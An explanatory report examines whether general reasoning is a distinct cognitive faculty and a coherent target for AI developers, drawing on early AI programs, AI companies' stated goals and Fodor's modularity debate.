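# Whether general reasoning is a distinct cognitive faculty and a coherent target for AI automation

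## The question and the terms it turns on

General reasoning is the ability to draw conclusions, make plans and solve problems across many subjects, as opposed to skill in one of them. Psychologists, philosophers and neuroscientists disagree about whether people have a distinct mental capacity of that kind, but companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) have taken something like it as a goal. Whether people have such a capacity is a separate question from whether "a machine that reasons in general" is a definite enough description to aim at.

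In a single day, an engineer might prove for a child's homework that the square root of two is not a fraction, plan a rail journey from Lisbon to Warsaw, and work out why the dishwasher no longer drains. A current AI model can do all three from typed requests. In each task, the solver works towards a goal through intermediate steps and drops the steps that lead nowhere. Pizlo's *Problem Solving* accordingly classes planning a tour of several countries, playing chess and proving the Pythagorean theorem together as goal-directed activity. But this similarity does not establish that the same capacity is responsible each time. The proof draws on facts about whole numbers, the journey on timetables and the diagnosis on knowledge of pumps and hoses, and plenty of people who could plan the journey could not produce the proof. The solver may be using one capacity with different facts, three separate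 capacities, or some mixture.

Hirschfeld and Gelman, who edited an influential collection on the subject, write that most researchers long believed people use one general set of reasoning abilities for mathematics, language learning, kinship terms and disease concepts. A growing number of researchers then came to think that many cognitive abilities are specialised for particular types of information.

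### Three readings of "general reasoning"

Part of the disagreement comes from the phrase itself, which can express at least three different claims:

- The separate-system reading: a mind or an AI model contains one mechanism that does the reasoning, whatever the topic. This is a claim about how the thing works inside.
- The common-factor reading: individuals who do well on one kind of reasoning task tend to do well on the others, so that a single statistical dimension accounts for most of the shared variation in their scores. Psychologists call the best-known such dimension the general factor, or *g*. The claim is about differences between individuals.
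- The breadth reading: a person or a system performs well on many kinds of task. This is a claim about results only.

A machine can have some breadth without a general reasoning mechanism. For example, one computer could run a theorem prover, a route planner and a fault finder, with a switch that reads each request and passes it to the right program. *On Generality and Problem Solving* (Feigenbaum, Buchanan and Lederberg, 1970) discusses this design as the "big switch hypothesis", on which generality consists in having an array of specialists and moving between them. The paper also notes a weakness in the design, which is that someone or something has to set the switch. Spotting a keyword may be enough for a familiar request, but deciding which specialist to call for an unfamiliar problem might itself take a good deal of reasoning.

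Suppose the same three programs run on fifty computers of different speeds, and we count how many problems of each type every computer solves in an hour. If each count is the computer's speed multiplied by a constant for the type of problem, the three sets of scores correlate perfectly. The common factor is processor speed, even though the prover, the planner and the fault finder share no reasoning mechanism. Conversely, fifty identical computers each running one general reasoner would show no common factor, because a factor needs differences between individuals. A general reasoner with no information about dishwashers would also fail to find the blocked hose, so a separate reasoning system does not guarantee breadth.

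### Faculties and domains

"Faculty", the older word for a basic power of the mind, has two traditional meanings, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on modularity. It can mean a capacity, so that the faculty of judgment is the ability to make judgments, or it can mean whatever underlying structure makes that ability possible. In this report, "faculty" means a distinct mental capacity, which may or may not have a separate mechanism behind it.

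Traditional writers used the word "faculty" only for capacities they took to be fundamental, which usually meant innate and not explicable as a combination of others. No one has proposed a separate faculty for playing chess, balancing a chequebook or booking flights. Descartes denied that judgment was a faculty because he thought judgments came from the will and the intellect working together. General reasoning might likewise be a real ability but not a faculty, if it results from memory, attention and language in combination.

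Critics have also long complained that faculties explain nothing. Saying that people can reason because they have a faculty of reason only restates the observation. Anyone who posits a general reasoning system therefore needs evidence beyond the fact that people reason, such as an account of what the system computes or how it could fail while other abilities survive.

AI researchers also use the word "faculty", mostly to mean a capacity. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, lists reasoning among ten "cognitive faculties" and states that the list concerns what a system can accomplish, not how it does so. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a term with several competing definitions.) A high reasoning score under that framework would be evidence of good performance, but it would not show whether reasoning is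 a separate system.

A general faculty is usually called domain-general. Margolis and Laurence (2023), in *Making sense of domain specificity*, define a domain as a subject matter, such as animals, tools or faces. Roughly, a domain-specific mechanism is directed at one subject matter and a domain-general mechanism at several. The distinction depends on the number of subjects, not the number of things in them. A mechanism limited to the natural numbers would handle infinitely many objects but would still be domain-specific. By the same reasoning, an AI system that could prove any theorem in arithmetic would have shown great power in one domain, but not generality. A domain-specific mechanism also doesn't have to be innate. Margolis and Laurence see no reason to exclude a chess player's acquired expertise.

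The logical rule modus ponens lets us infer "Q" from "if P then Q" and "P". The philosopher Jerry Fodor pointed out that the rule looks domain-specific, because it applies only to arguments of that form, but also domain-general, because P and Q can be about anything. If domains are subject matters, the rule seems better described as domain-general, and people usually call reasoning general in this sense. Fodor proposed that the domain-general part of the mind is what he called the central systems, which reason and make decisions.

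### Reasoning, planning, problem solving and intelligence

Writers on this subject often don't distinguish between these four words, and when they do, they disagree about which includes which. Burnell and colleagues define reasoning as drawing valid conclusions and making inferences by applying logical principles. They class planning as an executive function, one of the abilities that support goal-directed behaviour, and treat problem solving as a composite that draws on several faculties. The Cognitive Atlas, in its entry *problem solving*, instead lists problem solving as a kind of reasoning. Pizlo counts both planning and theorem proving as problem solving.

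Reasoning is getting from some information to a conclusion it supports. In the train journey example, this includes concluding that a traveller who reaches Paris at nine will miss the eight o'clock connection. Planning is choosing and ordering the legs before setting out. Problem solving is getting from a starting situation to a goal when the route is not obvious, and it normally involves both reasoning and planning, along with a lot of knowledge. Intelligence is broader still and usually includes learning and memory as well. It is also the least settled of the four terms. *Defining intelligence* (Gignac and Szodorai, 2024) notes that researchers have struggled to find a widely accepted definition of human intelligence, and that the same difficulty exists in AI.

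Two studies of "reasoning" may therefore have measured different things, and their tasks are a better guide to what they measured than the label is.

### From the General Problem Solver to expert systems

AI researchers tried early on to build the separate system directly. In the late 1950s Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and the programmer Cliff Shaw wrote the General Problem Solver (GPS), a program that kept its method for solving problems apart from its information about any particular problem. It used means-ends analysis, which compares the present state with the goal and looks for an action that would reduce a difference between them. If that action is not yet possible, making it possible becomes a new, smaller goal. For example, a traveller in Lisbon who wants to be in Warsaw can reduce the distance by taking a train, but boarding the train requires a ticket, so buying one becomes the new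 goal. Given suitable descriptions, GPS could prove theorems and solve puzzles with this one procedure, but it never solved real-world problems. Feigenbaum and colleagues pointed out that specific tasks are hard to translate into the general format, and that methods that apply to everything tend to be weaker than specialised methods, which can exploit each extra fact about a problem. Many researchers turned instead to expert systems. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, define these as programs that apply substantial knowledge of specific areas of expertise to solving problems, and add that their success often came from that narrow focus.

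Heuristic DENDRAL, a program built by Feigenbaum and colleagues, worked out the structure of an unknown molecule from its mass spectrum, a record of the fragments into which the molecule breaks. Its general procedure generated every chemically plausible structure, predicted the spectrum of each and compared the predictions with the data. In principle this worked for any molecule within the program's scope, but it was slow and used a lot of computation. The team then added specialised methods for particular chemical families. For one family, the amines, they estimated that the specialised method ran up to thirty thousand times faster than the most general one. The later case study *DENDRAL* presents the lesson as a "knowledge principle", which holds that intelligence in machines and people comes mainly from specific knowledge, and that a simple method of inference is enough to use it.

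DENDRAL still fell back on the general procedure whenever no specialist fitted, and Feigenbaum and colleagues thought this default might be the most important position on the switch. They also suggested that the ability to learn new specialities as needed may matter most in human problem solving. On this view, people's generality lies in how they learn, however narrow the skills they acquire.

### Language models, benchmarks and reasoning models

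The present debate centres on language models, which learn in a way that Newell and Simon's program, GPS, did not. A language model is a neural network, in effect a very large set of adjustable numbers, that developers train to predict text. Given a passage, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Software picks one, adds it to the passage and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. During training, an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers to make the tokens that came next in the training text more probable. The procedure is the same whether the text is a proof or a recipe. Developers do not program a problem-solving method separately from the facts, as Newell and Simon did in GPS, so researchers have to investigate whether the trained network contains anything like a separate reasoner.

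Reinforcement learning is a further kind of training in which a model makes many attempts at a task, a scoring rule gives each attempt a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded kinds of attempt more likely. A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained, largely through reinforcement learning, to work through intermediate steps before it answers. Mathematics and programming suit this method because a computer can check a final answer or run code, whereas no such check exists for a good legal strategy or a wise choice of research topic. The name "reasoning model" describes how the model arrives at its answers. It applies whether or not a general reasoning system has formed inside the model, and whether or not practice on mathematics makes the model any better at diagnosing a faulty dishwasher.

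Developers usually measure progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Psychologists say a test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is meant to measure, and a benchmark labeled "reasoning" may lack it. For instance, a model may score well by recall if the answers were in its training text. Burnell and colleagues therefore ask for test items that developers keep private and outside parties verify. They also ask for several task formats for each ability, because the quirks of a single format can raise or lower the scores of both people and AI systems.

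### Four tests of a coherent target

Whether general reasoning is a coherent target for automation is a separate question from whether it is a distinct faculty, and it needs its own criteria. The four criteria below are working tests, not an established standard.

| Test | What a target needs in order to pass | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | A description that settles which tasks count | "Make it clever", which leaves open whether telling jokes counts |
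| Agreement | Independent measures that rank systems in roughly the same order | Two reasoning benchmarks that put the same ten models in unrelated orders |
| Transfer | Gains that reach domains in which the system had no training | Training on geometry that improves geometry and nothing else |
| End point | A result that observers can recognise as success | A standard that judges raise each time a system meets it |

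A target could pass all four even if no separate faculty exists. Physical fitness, for example, depends on the heart, lungs and muscles rather than on a single organ. An army can still say which exercises count, find that different fitness tests mostly pick out the same recruits, see running practice improve a recruit's cycling, and set a pass mark. General reasoning in an AI system might be similar. Even transfer does not establish a separate faculty. A gain that spreads from mathematics to medicine may come from one mechanism at work in both, but it may also come from the model getting better at reading the question or picking up a habit of checking its work, neither of which is a general reasoning faculty.

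The transfer test is needed because a target could pass the other three tests without being general. A developer could list a thousand kinds of task, train a system on each, and announce success when it passed them all. That target has a boundary and an end point, and the measures might well agree. But without transfer, "general" would only be a name for the list, and the system would need fresh training for any kind of task not on it.

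Conversely, even if people turn out to have a single reasoning mechanism, "build a machine that reasons in general" could still be a poor target if laboratories could not agree on what such a machine should be able to do.

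## What developers say they are trying to automate

AI companies describe their goals as building a capacity, such as intelligence or reasoning; as matching or replacing a kind of worker, such as a researcher; or as automating a share of the economy's work. These targets differ, although executives often switch between them. A system could reason well but be useless as an employee because it forgets each day's work overnight. A collection of narrow programs could take over half the work in an economy without being able to reason about anything unfamiliar.

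OpenAI has used all three descriptions. Its 2018 Charter defines AGI by a share of work, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Our vision for the future of AGI*, a page on the company's website, instead defines it by a capacity, as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". When the chief executive, Sam Altman, restated the company's mission in April 2026, he used neither definition and wrote only that OpenAI wants as many people as possible to have "truly general AI" (*Our principles*, Altman 2026). Five months later, the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, listed three priorities: building an automated AI researcher, delivering the benefits of scientific progress and economic growth, and providing everyone with a "personal AGI" (*An Alien Mind*, Pachocki 2026). The automated researcher is a worker, and OpenAI has set a date of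 March 2028 for building it.

The Charter's definition is ambiguous. "Most" work could mean most tasks, most hours or most wages, and a system might meet the definition by one measure but not another. If people move into new jobs as machines take over the old ones, the share of work at which a system outperforms them could fall without the system getting any worse. The definition also doesn't require much generality, since self-driving ploughs and harvesters could meet it in a country where nine in ten people farmed.

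### The other companies

Google DeepMind describes its commitment as "solving intelligence, to advance science", so its target is a capacity. Its co-founder Demis Hassabis, who was chief executive until he became chair in 2026, defines AGI as a system with all human cognitive capabilities, including the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists (Kahn, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, 2026). He thinks proving existing conjectures would not be enough, because great mathematicians also think of important new ones.

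Hassabis's definition sets a rough boundary by including anything a human mind can do. It is harder to tell when a system has met the definition, because someone would have to check every capability and there is no agreed list (Google DeepMind's ten faculties are one attempt). A system that did meet it would be more general than any one person, since no one both composes like Bach and does physics like Einstein.

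In September 2026 the company opened the DeepMind Institute, which publishes essays on AGI. According to Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, the institute's directors define AGI in nearly the same way as Hassabis, who is one of them, and expect the remaining gaps to close soon. The institute says its essays do not represent Google's official view. One of them, *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026), instead suggests that AGI may arrive as "societies of agents", an agent being an AI system that carries out a series of actions towards a goal. Together, the agents would be able to do more than any one model. Such a society might have all the breadth Hassabis asks for and still contain no single general reasoner.

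Kahn reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, forecast at Davos in January 2026 that AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year, reach "Nobel-level" research in several fields within two, and eliminate half of white-collar jobs within five. These predictions are not a specification of what Anthropic is building, and they would be hard to use as one. Statisticians could count the lost jobs, but employers also cut jobs for reasons unrelated to AI, and a Nobel committee may take decades to recognise a discovery.

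Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wants to build "superintelligence", which Kahn explains as AI smarter than all humans combined. This explanation describes a capacity without specifying which abilities count or how to add up the intelligence of eight billion people.

Yann LeCun, who left Meta in late 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, wants to build something narrower: a world model, a system that can predict what will happen next and connect causes with effects. AMI Labs hopes to train such models on video. LeCun argues that planning depends on prediction, because choosing an action means knowing roughly what it will lead to. He thinks language models cannot do this well enough and will never reach human-level intelligence. As evidence, he points out that AI can pass the bar exam and write code, but nobody has a domestic robot. His target is more clearly defined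 than superintelligence, and a robot that could tidy an unfamiliar kitchen would be a recognisable sign of success. But a good world model would be only one part of general reasoning. Checking a proof about whole numbers, for instance, doesn't seem to require predictions about the physical world.

### What Hassabis says is missing

Hassabis has several times listed what AI still lacks, which suggests what Google DeepMind thinks it has to build. In an interview that probably dates from January 2025, he named reasoning, hierarchical planning and long-term memory. Hierarchical planning means breaking an action into smaller and smaller actions, as "get to Warsaw" includes "get to Paris", which includes "buy a ticket". He also complained that models were very strong in some areas and surprisingly weak in others. The forum post *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed* quotes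 the interview and records that he later added world models and continual learning, which is learning that continues after training has finished.

Inconsistent performance bears most directly on whether models have a general reasoning ability. In an interview transcribed in Versolexis' *The future of intelligence*, Hassabis observed that AI systems had won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, yet made trivial mistakes on logic problems when someone posed the question in a certain way. A person who could win such a medal would not normally make those mistakes.

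Hassabis's list has changed little since. In early 2026 he told CMSWire that AGI might need one or two more big breakthroughs, in areas such as continual learning, memory, and long-term reasoning and planning. At Davos he added learning from a few examples. In April, according to 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (2026), he named continual learning, memory, reasoning and consistency. That summary omits planning, but this is weak evidence that he considers it solved. His forecast has changed much more: in December 2025 he put AGI five to ten years away, and by October 2026 he expected it in 2028 or 2029. 24matins attributes his confidence partly to progress with agents.

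Hassabis lists reasoning as one of several missing abilities, so in his view perfect reasoning alone would not amount to AGI. He asks for "better" memory and reasoning but doesn't say how good either has to be.

Pachocki accepts that continual learning is the goal but thinks language models already do a version of it, since they can learn a new task from instructions and examples in the text they are given. He thinks reinforcement learning teaches them to do this more efficiently. The two men may therefore want the same ability and disagree about whether it needs a new invention or more of the existing methods.

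### OpenAI's research intern and automated researcher

OpenAI has been more specific than its competitors about the worker it wants to build. In autumn 2025, as The Information reported, Pachocki said the company expected to have AI that could do intern-level research by September 2026, and more advanced AI research by March 2028. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) that it had reached the intern goal "according to our measurements". It defines a research intern as a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

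About six months earlier, Pachocki had said in a podcast interview that the intern and the researcher differ in how long the system can work on its own and how specific its instructions have to be (edited transcript in The Transcript Desk, *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*). Someone might ask an intern to try a particular idea for improving a model, or to run an evaluation differently. A researcher could act on instructions as broad as "improve the models" or "solve alignment", the problem of getting AI systems to do what people would want. He did not expect systems of that kind in 2026. He also said that a person supervising an intern still has to supply an overall vision and see which pieces of work fit together.

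The intern goal passes the boundary test fairly well. A task counts if a person has already defined it and a skilled researcher could finish it in at most a few days. Success is less clear, because the definition sets no minimum success rate and no limit on how much help the system may have. OpenAI reports that people intervened in over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range. An intern that finished nine in ten tasks would be much more useful than one that finished three in ten, but both would fit the definition. OpenAI also set the goal, defined it and judged the result itself.

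The automated researcher is defined even more vaguely. OpenAI describes it as a system that can work under human supervision to advance deep learning (the training of large neural networks) and alignment. Kahn (2026) explains in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that such a system would choose its own research questions and need less human help to run experiments. But how long a system works on its own and how vague its instructions can be are both matters of degree, and OpenAI has not said where on either scale an intern becomes a researcher. Observers in March 2028 could therefore disagree about whether the company had met its goal even if they agreed on everything the system had done.

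### AI research as a list of tasks

One way to make the goal more definite is to list what AI researchers do. Economists who study automation usually start with O\*NET, a database of the tasks and skills involved in about a thousand US occupations. The research group Epoch AI found O\*NET too vague for this purpose in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho. The paper's example is the closest occupation, "Computer and Information Research Scientists". The first task listed there is to analyse problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software, which could describe almost anything an AI engineer does.

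The three authors compiled their own list of more than sixty tasks in six categories. The last column of the table below gives an invented example of a judgement that might arise in each category.

| Phase | What it covers | A judgement it might involve |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | Whether a disappointing project deserves another month |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Which of twenty possible experiments would be most informative |
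| Build | Code and datasets | Whether a dataset resembles what users will ask |
| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, keeping models available to users | Whether to stop a training run that looks odd |
| Analyse | Experiments, models, deployment, work from outside | What an unexpected result means |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | Which results colleagues need to hear about |

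The authors divided a task further whenever AI seemed likely to automate its parts at very different times. They rated each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. At 3, AI does large chunks of the work, but a person makes the decisions and puts the pieces together. They acknowledge that the ratings are quite subjective.

Every phase can involve judgement, but deciding and designing seem to involve the most, because their main product is a choice among options that nobody has listed in advance. AI researchers call this skill "research taste", which the forum post *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* defines as the intuitions and good judgement that guide a researcher through open-ended decisions. Epoch AI made its list more detailed around such decisions, such as whether to scale up a particular training recipe, because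 people disagree about them. In an earlier Epoch AI study, *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024), the interviewees thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas. Two years later, OpenAI similarly reported that its own people still set priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by Epoch AI's phases and found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the text. That fraction may be a poor measure of the agents' ability to plan. A decision to abandon a project takes one sentence, while the code for a project can run to thousands of lines, so planning would produce little text even if agents did all the planning.

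### A capacity or a list of jobs?

The intern target is defined by a list of tasks rather than a general capacity to reason. A person supplies the tasks, and the system has to complete them, whether with one reasoning mechanism or sixty specialised ones. Epoch AI's breakdown supplies the boundary that "researcher" lacks, but the percentage automated depends on how the tasks are divided. If AI fully automates 45 of 60 tasks, the figure is 75 per cent. Splitting one of the remaining tasks into five lowers it to about 70 per cent, although the AI has not changed. The list also describes how people do AI research today. Epoch AI points out that AI systems might make progress in very different ways, or skip some tasks altogether, such as writing memos for colleagues.

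The automated researcher Pachocki describes has to do more than complete a longer list of tasks. Told to "improve the models", it has to write the list itself, work out which items matter, and notice when to change them. Feigenbaum and colleagues ran into the same problem with their big switch, since an array of specialists still needs something to choose between them. So "automated researcher" does refer to a capacity, roughly the ability to turn a vague goal into a series of well-chosen tasks.

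Even so, the ability to do AI research need not be a general capacity. AI research is a single subject matter, and if a system made excellent decisions about training runs but poor ones about everything else, its expertise would be domain-specific by Margolis and Laurence's definition, like a chess player's. OpenAI could therefore build its automated researcher and still not have a machine that reasons in general. The company is also interested in AI research because better AI researchers could build better AI. Pachocki expects AI to play a growing part in its own development, a process known as recursive self-improvement.

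### Why developers started with mathematics and code

Developers nevertheless expect skill in a few subjects to lead to skill in many. Pachocki said that OpenAI had used mathematics to guide its progress because a problem can be very hard and still have a definite answer. Researchers could see that the models failed at simple problems at first and later only at harder ones, such as olympiad problems, so it was obvious what to work on next. Code is also relatively easy to check, but Pachocki thinks good software is harder to judge than a proof. A program may pass its tests and still be badly organised or fail in unusual cases.

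Among his reasons for expecting progress to spread, he said there was a definite transfer from mathematical reasoning to AI research, and that many of OpenAI's best researchers trained as mathematicians or in other theoretical fields. This is rather weak evidence about AI, because people who do well in mathematics may have been good at many things before they studied it. They would then make good AI researchers even if the mathematics taught them nothing useful.

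Pachocki also thinks long tasks are hard to train for, for much the same reason as law or medicine, where success is hard to measure even at the end. A mathematician with a year to solve a precisely stated problem will know at the end whether the solution works, but may not know what to do on the first day. In both cases, a model has to judge whether it is making progress. Pachocki expects models to acquire some of this ability simply from predicting text, because they learn what good unfinished work looks like, and he reports encouraging signs from reinforcement learning in fields where results are harder to check.

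The comparison is plausible, but a model can learn much less from outcomes in law than in mathematics. In mathematics, it can eventually use the final answer to correct its judgement about the first day's work. A lawyer may win with a bad strategy or lose with a good one. Progress in judging long mathematical projects might therefore carry over only partly to law.

Pachocki's essay contains some evidence that skill in one area carries over only partly to others. He writes that current training methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than other abilities. He also says that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics research with additional focus, but has chosen to prioritize automating AI research. OpenAI would not need to choose if work on either subject improved the other just as much. Experiments are needed to determine how far skill carries over.

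Pachocki writes, however, that AI only has to surpass enough human abilities, not all of them, to be very useful or very dangerous. On that view, OpenAI could achieve much of what it wants with a machine that was still worse than people at many kinds of reasoning.

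## Philosophical arguments for and against a general system of thought

Jerry Fodor gave the best-known argument that people have a general system of thought, but he doubted that cognitive science could explain how it works. If he was right on both points, AI companies are trying to automate the part of the mind that researchers understand least. His opponents think reasoning, like vision, is done by many specialised systems.

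### Fodor's modules

*The Modularity of Mind* (Fodor, 1983) revived the idea that the mind has faculties. Fodor was most interested in faculties that are mechanisms rather than bodies of knowledge. One of his examples is that people can repeat only about seven unrelated syllables after hearing them once. A memory mechanism with limited capacity would explain this better than knowledge of a rule to forget the eighth syllable.

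Fodor called some mental mechanisms modules, meaning that they have most of the nine features below, to varying degrees. Most of the examples come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009).

| Feature | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Domain specificity | The system handles a narrow subject matter | Recognising faces |
| Mandatory operation | It runs whether or not the person wants it to | English speakers cannot hear English as mere noise |
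| Limited central access | The person cannot inspect its intermediate steps | Listeners notice what a sentence means, not how they analysed its sounds |
| Speed | It takes about half a second or less | People can repeat speech a quarter of a second behind the speaker |
| Encapsulation | It uses only its input and its own store of information | Some visual illusions persist after people understand them |
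| Shallow outputs | It delivers simple descriptions | Vision may report "dog" or "chair", but not "proton" |
| Fixed neural architecture | It has its own brain circuits | A proposed area for detecting motion |
| Characteristic breakdown | Damage can remove it and spare the rest | Some people cannot recognise faces but are otherwise normal |
| Characteristic development | It appears on a regular schedule | Children say single words at about twelve months |

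Encapsulation is the most important of these features. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines have the same length, but one ends in ordinary arrowheads and the other in arrowheads that point inwards. The second line looks longer. Viewers who measure the lines learn that they are equal but still see them as unequal, because the visual system cannot use that knowledge. Encapsulation also helps to explain some of the other features. For instance, a system with little information to search can work quickly.

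Psychologists have challenged the claim that perception is encapsulated. When a cough hides the first sound of a word ending in "-eel", listeners hear "wheel" if the sentence goes on to mention an axle and "peel" if it mentions an orange. Their hearing seems to draw on what they know about axles and oranges. If perception often works like this, the contrast between perception and thought is less sharp than Fodor believed. His argument about thought could still be correct, because it does not depend on perception being modular.

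### Why thought might not be modular

In Fodor's account, central systems use the output of perception to decide what to believe and what to do. He argued that deciding what to believe resembles confirming a scientific theory, and that both have two properties, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)* describes.

He called the first property isotropy, meaning that anything a person believes may turn out to be relevant to anything else they believe. In science, estimates of how long the sun had been burning once bore on whether evolution had had enough time. Similarly, someone whose dishwasher no longer drains may wonder whether rubble has blocked a shared pipe because they remember that the neighbours have had builders in, a fact that is unlikely to appear in a store of facts about dishwashers.

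The other property, which Fodor called Quinean after the philosopher W. V. Quine, is that how well a belief is supported depends on the person's whole system of beliefs. If the kitchen sink is also slow to empty and the bathroom smells, one blocked drain would explain all three problems more simply than three separate faults. Nobody could discover this by examining the sentence "the drain is blocked" on its own, because the simplicity comes from how that belief fits with the others.

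The argument then runs as follows:

1. Central systems settle what a person believes.
2. Settling beliefs is isotropic and Quinean.
3. An encapsulated system cannot do anything isotropic or Quinean, because it cannot consult the rest of what the person believes.
4. Modules are encapsulated.
5. Therefore central systems are not modules.

In *Moderately massive modularity*, Carruthers objects to comparing individual thought with science. He points out that scientists work together, criticise one another and keep written records, often over a lifetime, while an ordinary thinker has a few seconds or minutes and little outside help. The fact that scientists eventually connect distant subjects is therefore weak evidence that individuals routinely do so.

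Wilson (2004) objects on different grounds in *What Computations (Still, Still) Can't Do*, arguing that simplicity may be a standard good reasoning ought to meet, but it doesn't follow that people's minds apply it. Even if someone's beliefs end up simple and stable, this doesn't show that the process that produced them assessed their overall simplicity or stability, just as a crowd may leave a stadium evenly through all its exits without anyone counting the whole crowd.

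But there are everyday examples of isotropy too. Carruthers discusses one from the philosophers Gregory Currie and Kim Sterelny, in which Max's confederate says that he drew money from their London bank today. Max might doubt this because it is a public holiday in London, because the city had a blackout, or because someone saw the confederate in New York at lunchtime. Carruthers replies that a module for understanding other people could still be encapsulated, because it would only have to query other systems about whether the confederate really withdrew the money. This reply may work for that module, but some part of Max's mind still has to notice that a public holiday is relevant.

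The example supports a modest version of Fodor's premise, that no fixed boundary separates facts that might matter from facts that could not. It doesn't show that Max checks the story against everything he knows. The modest version is enough for the argument, which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, only requires that thought be relatively global, a claim it considers hard to deny.

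Fodor's argument also gives only limited support to the separate-system reading of "general reasoning". He argues that thought is not encapsulated, but this does not imply that a single mechanism does all the thinking. Several reasoning mechanisms could each have access to everything a person believes.

### The frame problem and Fodor's pessimism

Fodor believed that thinking is computation over sentence-like symbols in the mind. A computer can apply modus ponens just by checking the form of the sentences it is processing. But it cannot determine in the same way whether a belief makes the whole system of beliefs simpler, because that depends on sentences stored elsewhere. Comparing each new belief with all the others would take far too long.

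He also thought that science succeeds by isolating parts that behave much the same alone as they do within the whole system. Modules behave this way, but central systems do not. This led him to what he jokingly called the "First Law of the Non-Existence of Cognitive Science", which is that the more global a mental process is, the less anybody understands it. However, in a 1991 reply that Wilson quotes, he wrote that explaining central processes was not impossible in principle, but that "key ideas are missing".

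Fodor connected this difficulty with the frame problem, which began as a technical puzzle in AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* traces it to a 1969 paper by John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes. Suppose a program has rules stating that painting a box changes its colour and that moving the box changes its position. If someone paints the box blue and carries it into the garden, the program cannot deduce that the box is still blue, because its rules do not rule out that moving the box also changes its colour. A programmer can add a rule that moving things does not change their colour. But with 100 actions and 1,000 properties, the program would need nearly 100,000 such rules. Logicians have more or less solved this version of the problem with a default assumption that things stay as they are unless there is evidence to the contrary.

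Fodor and other philosophers were interested in the wider problem of how a thinker can tell which beliefs to reconsider. A robot that takes a cup out of a cupboard should update its belief about where the cup is, but not its belief about the room temperature. If there was a spoon in the cup, the robot should also update its belief about where the spoon is. It would miss this if it rechecked only its beliefs about the cup, but it would never finish its task if it rechecked every belief.

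Which facts the robot should check depends on its task. It can ignore the patch of shelf that the cup was covering when it is making tea, but not when it is cleaning the cupboard. Programmers could write rules about which facts matter in which situation, but the robot would then have to recognise the situation, which would already require working out which facts mattered. Fodor called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking".

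Fast search does not solve the problem. A search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second, but someone first has to realise that bananas and mandolins are worth looking up. Letting a robot stop thinking early, on the grounds that people overlook things too, does not solve it either, because the designer would still have to decide what the robot could safely overlook.

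Wilson thinks Fodor makes too much of the frame problem. Philosophers have not agreed on what justifies inferring the future from the past, yet people routinely do it. Similarly, people and useful programs rely on rough methods that usually work well enough. Wilson's examples include programs that look for a coherent explanation of the evidence without a guarantee of finding the best one. These are good reasons to doubt that global reasoning is beyond computation. But saying that people use rough methods does little to explain how Max picks out the public holiday from everything else he knows.

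### The case for a mind made of modules

According to the massive modularity hypothesis, the whole mind, including the parts that reason and plan, consists of modules. Its best-known defenders are Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, Dan Sperber, Steven Pinker and Peter Carruthers. They argue for it from evolution, the need for specialised knowledge and the limits of computation.

Cosmides and Tooby argue that specialised systems solve the problems our ancestors faced repeatedly, such as finding food and choosing mates, faster and more reliably than general ones. They conclude that natural selection should have favoured a mind made up of many specialised systems. Carruthers adds that complex organisms evolve bit by bit, which requires parts that can change independently.

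The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports several objections. One is that some parts of an organism cannot change independently. For example, evolution could not easily change the number of lungs without changing the body's left-right symmetry, and similar constraints apply to the growth of brain areas. The philosopher Richard Samuels also doubts that a large set of specialised devices would solve problems better than a few general ones with a library of specialised programs.

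In the argument from specialised knowledge, Carruthers notes that infants show some understanding of physical objects and other people's minds very early, on what seems to be little evidence. He concludes that they are born with specialised information, specialised ways of processing it, or both. Defenders of modules also cite experiments in which people reason better about cheating than about other subjects, even when the logic is the same.

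This is fairly good evidence for specialised knowledge, but weaker evidence for specialised reasoning mechanisms. Samuels has proposed a "library model", in which the mind stores innate information by subject but processes it with general methods. A child with such a mind would also learn about objects and people unusually quickly. The chemistry program DENDRAL worked much faster with specialised methods, but kept a general one to fall back on. A mind could therefore benefit from specialisation and still have a general reasoner.

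In the argument from computation, Carruthers uses Fodor's worry to argue against him. If the mind is a computer, its processes have to finish in a reasonable time. Carruthers argues that they can do so only if each has limited access to the person's other beliefs, and that modules are the only known way to limit that access. He therefore expects the mind to consist largely of modules.

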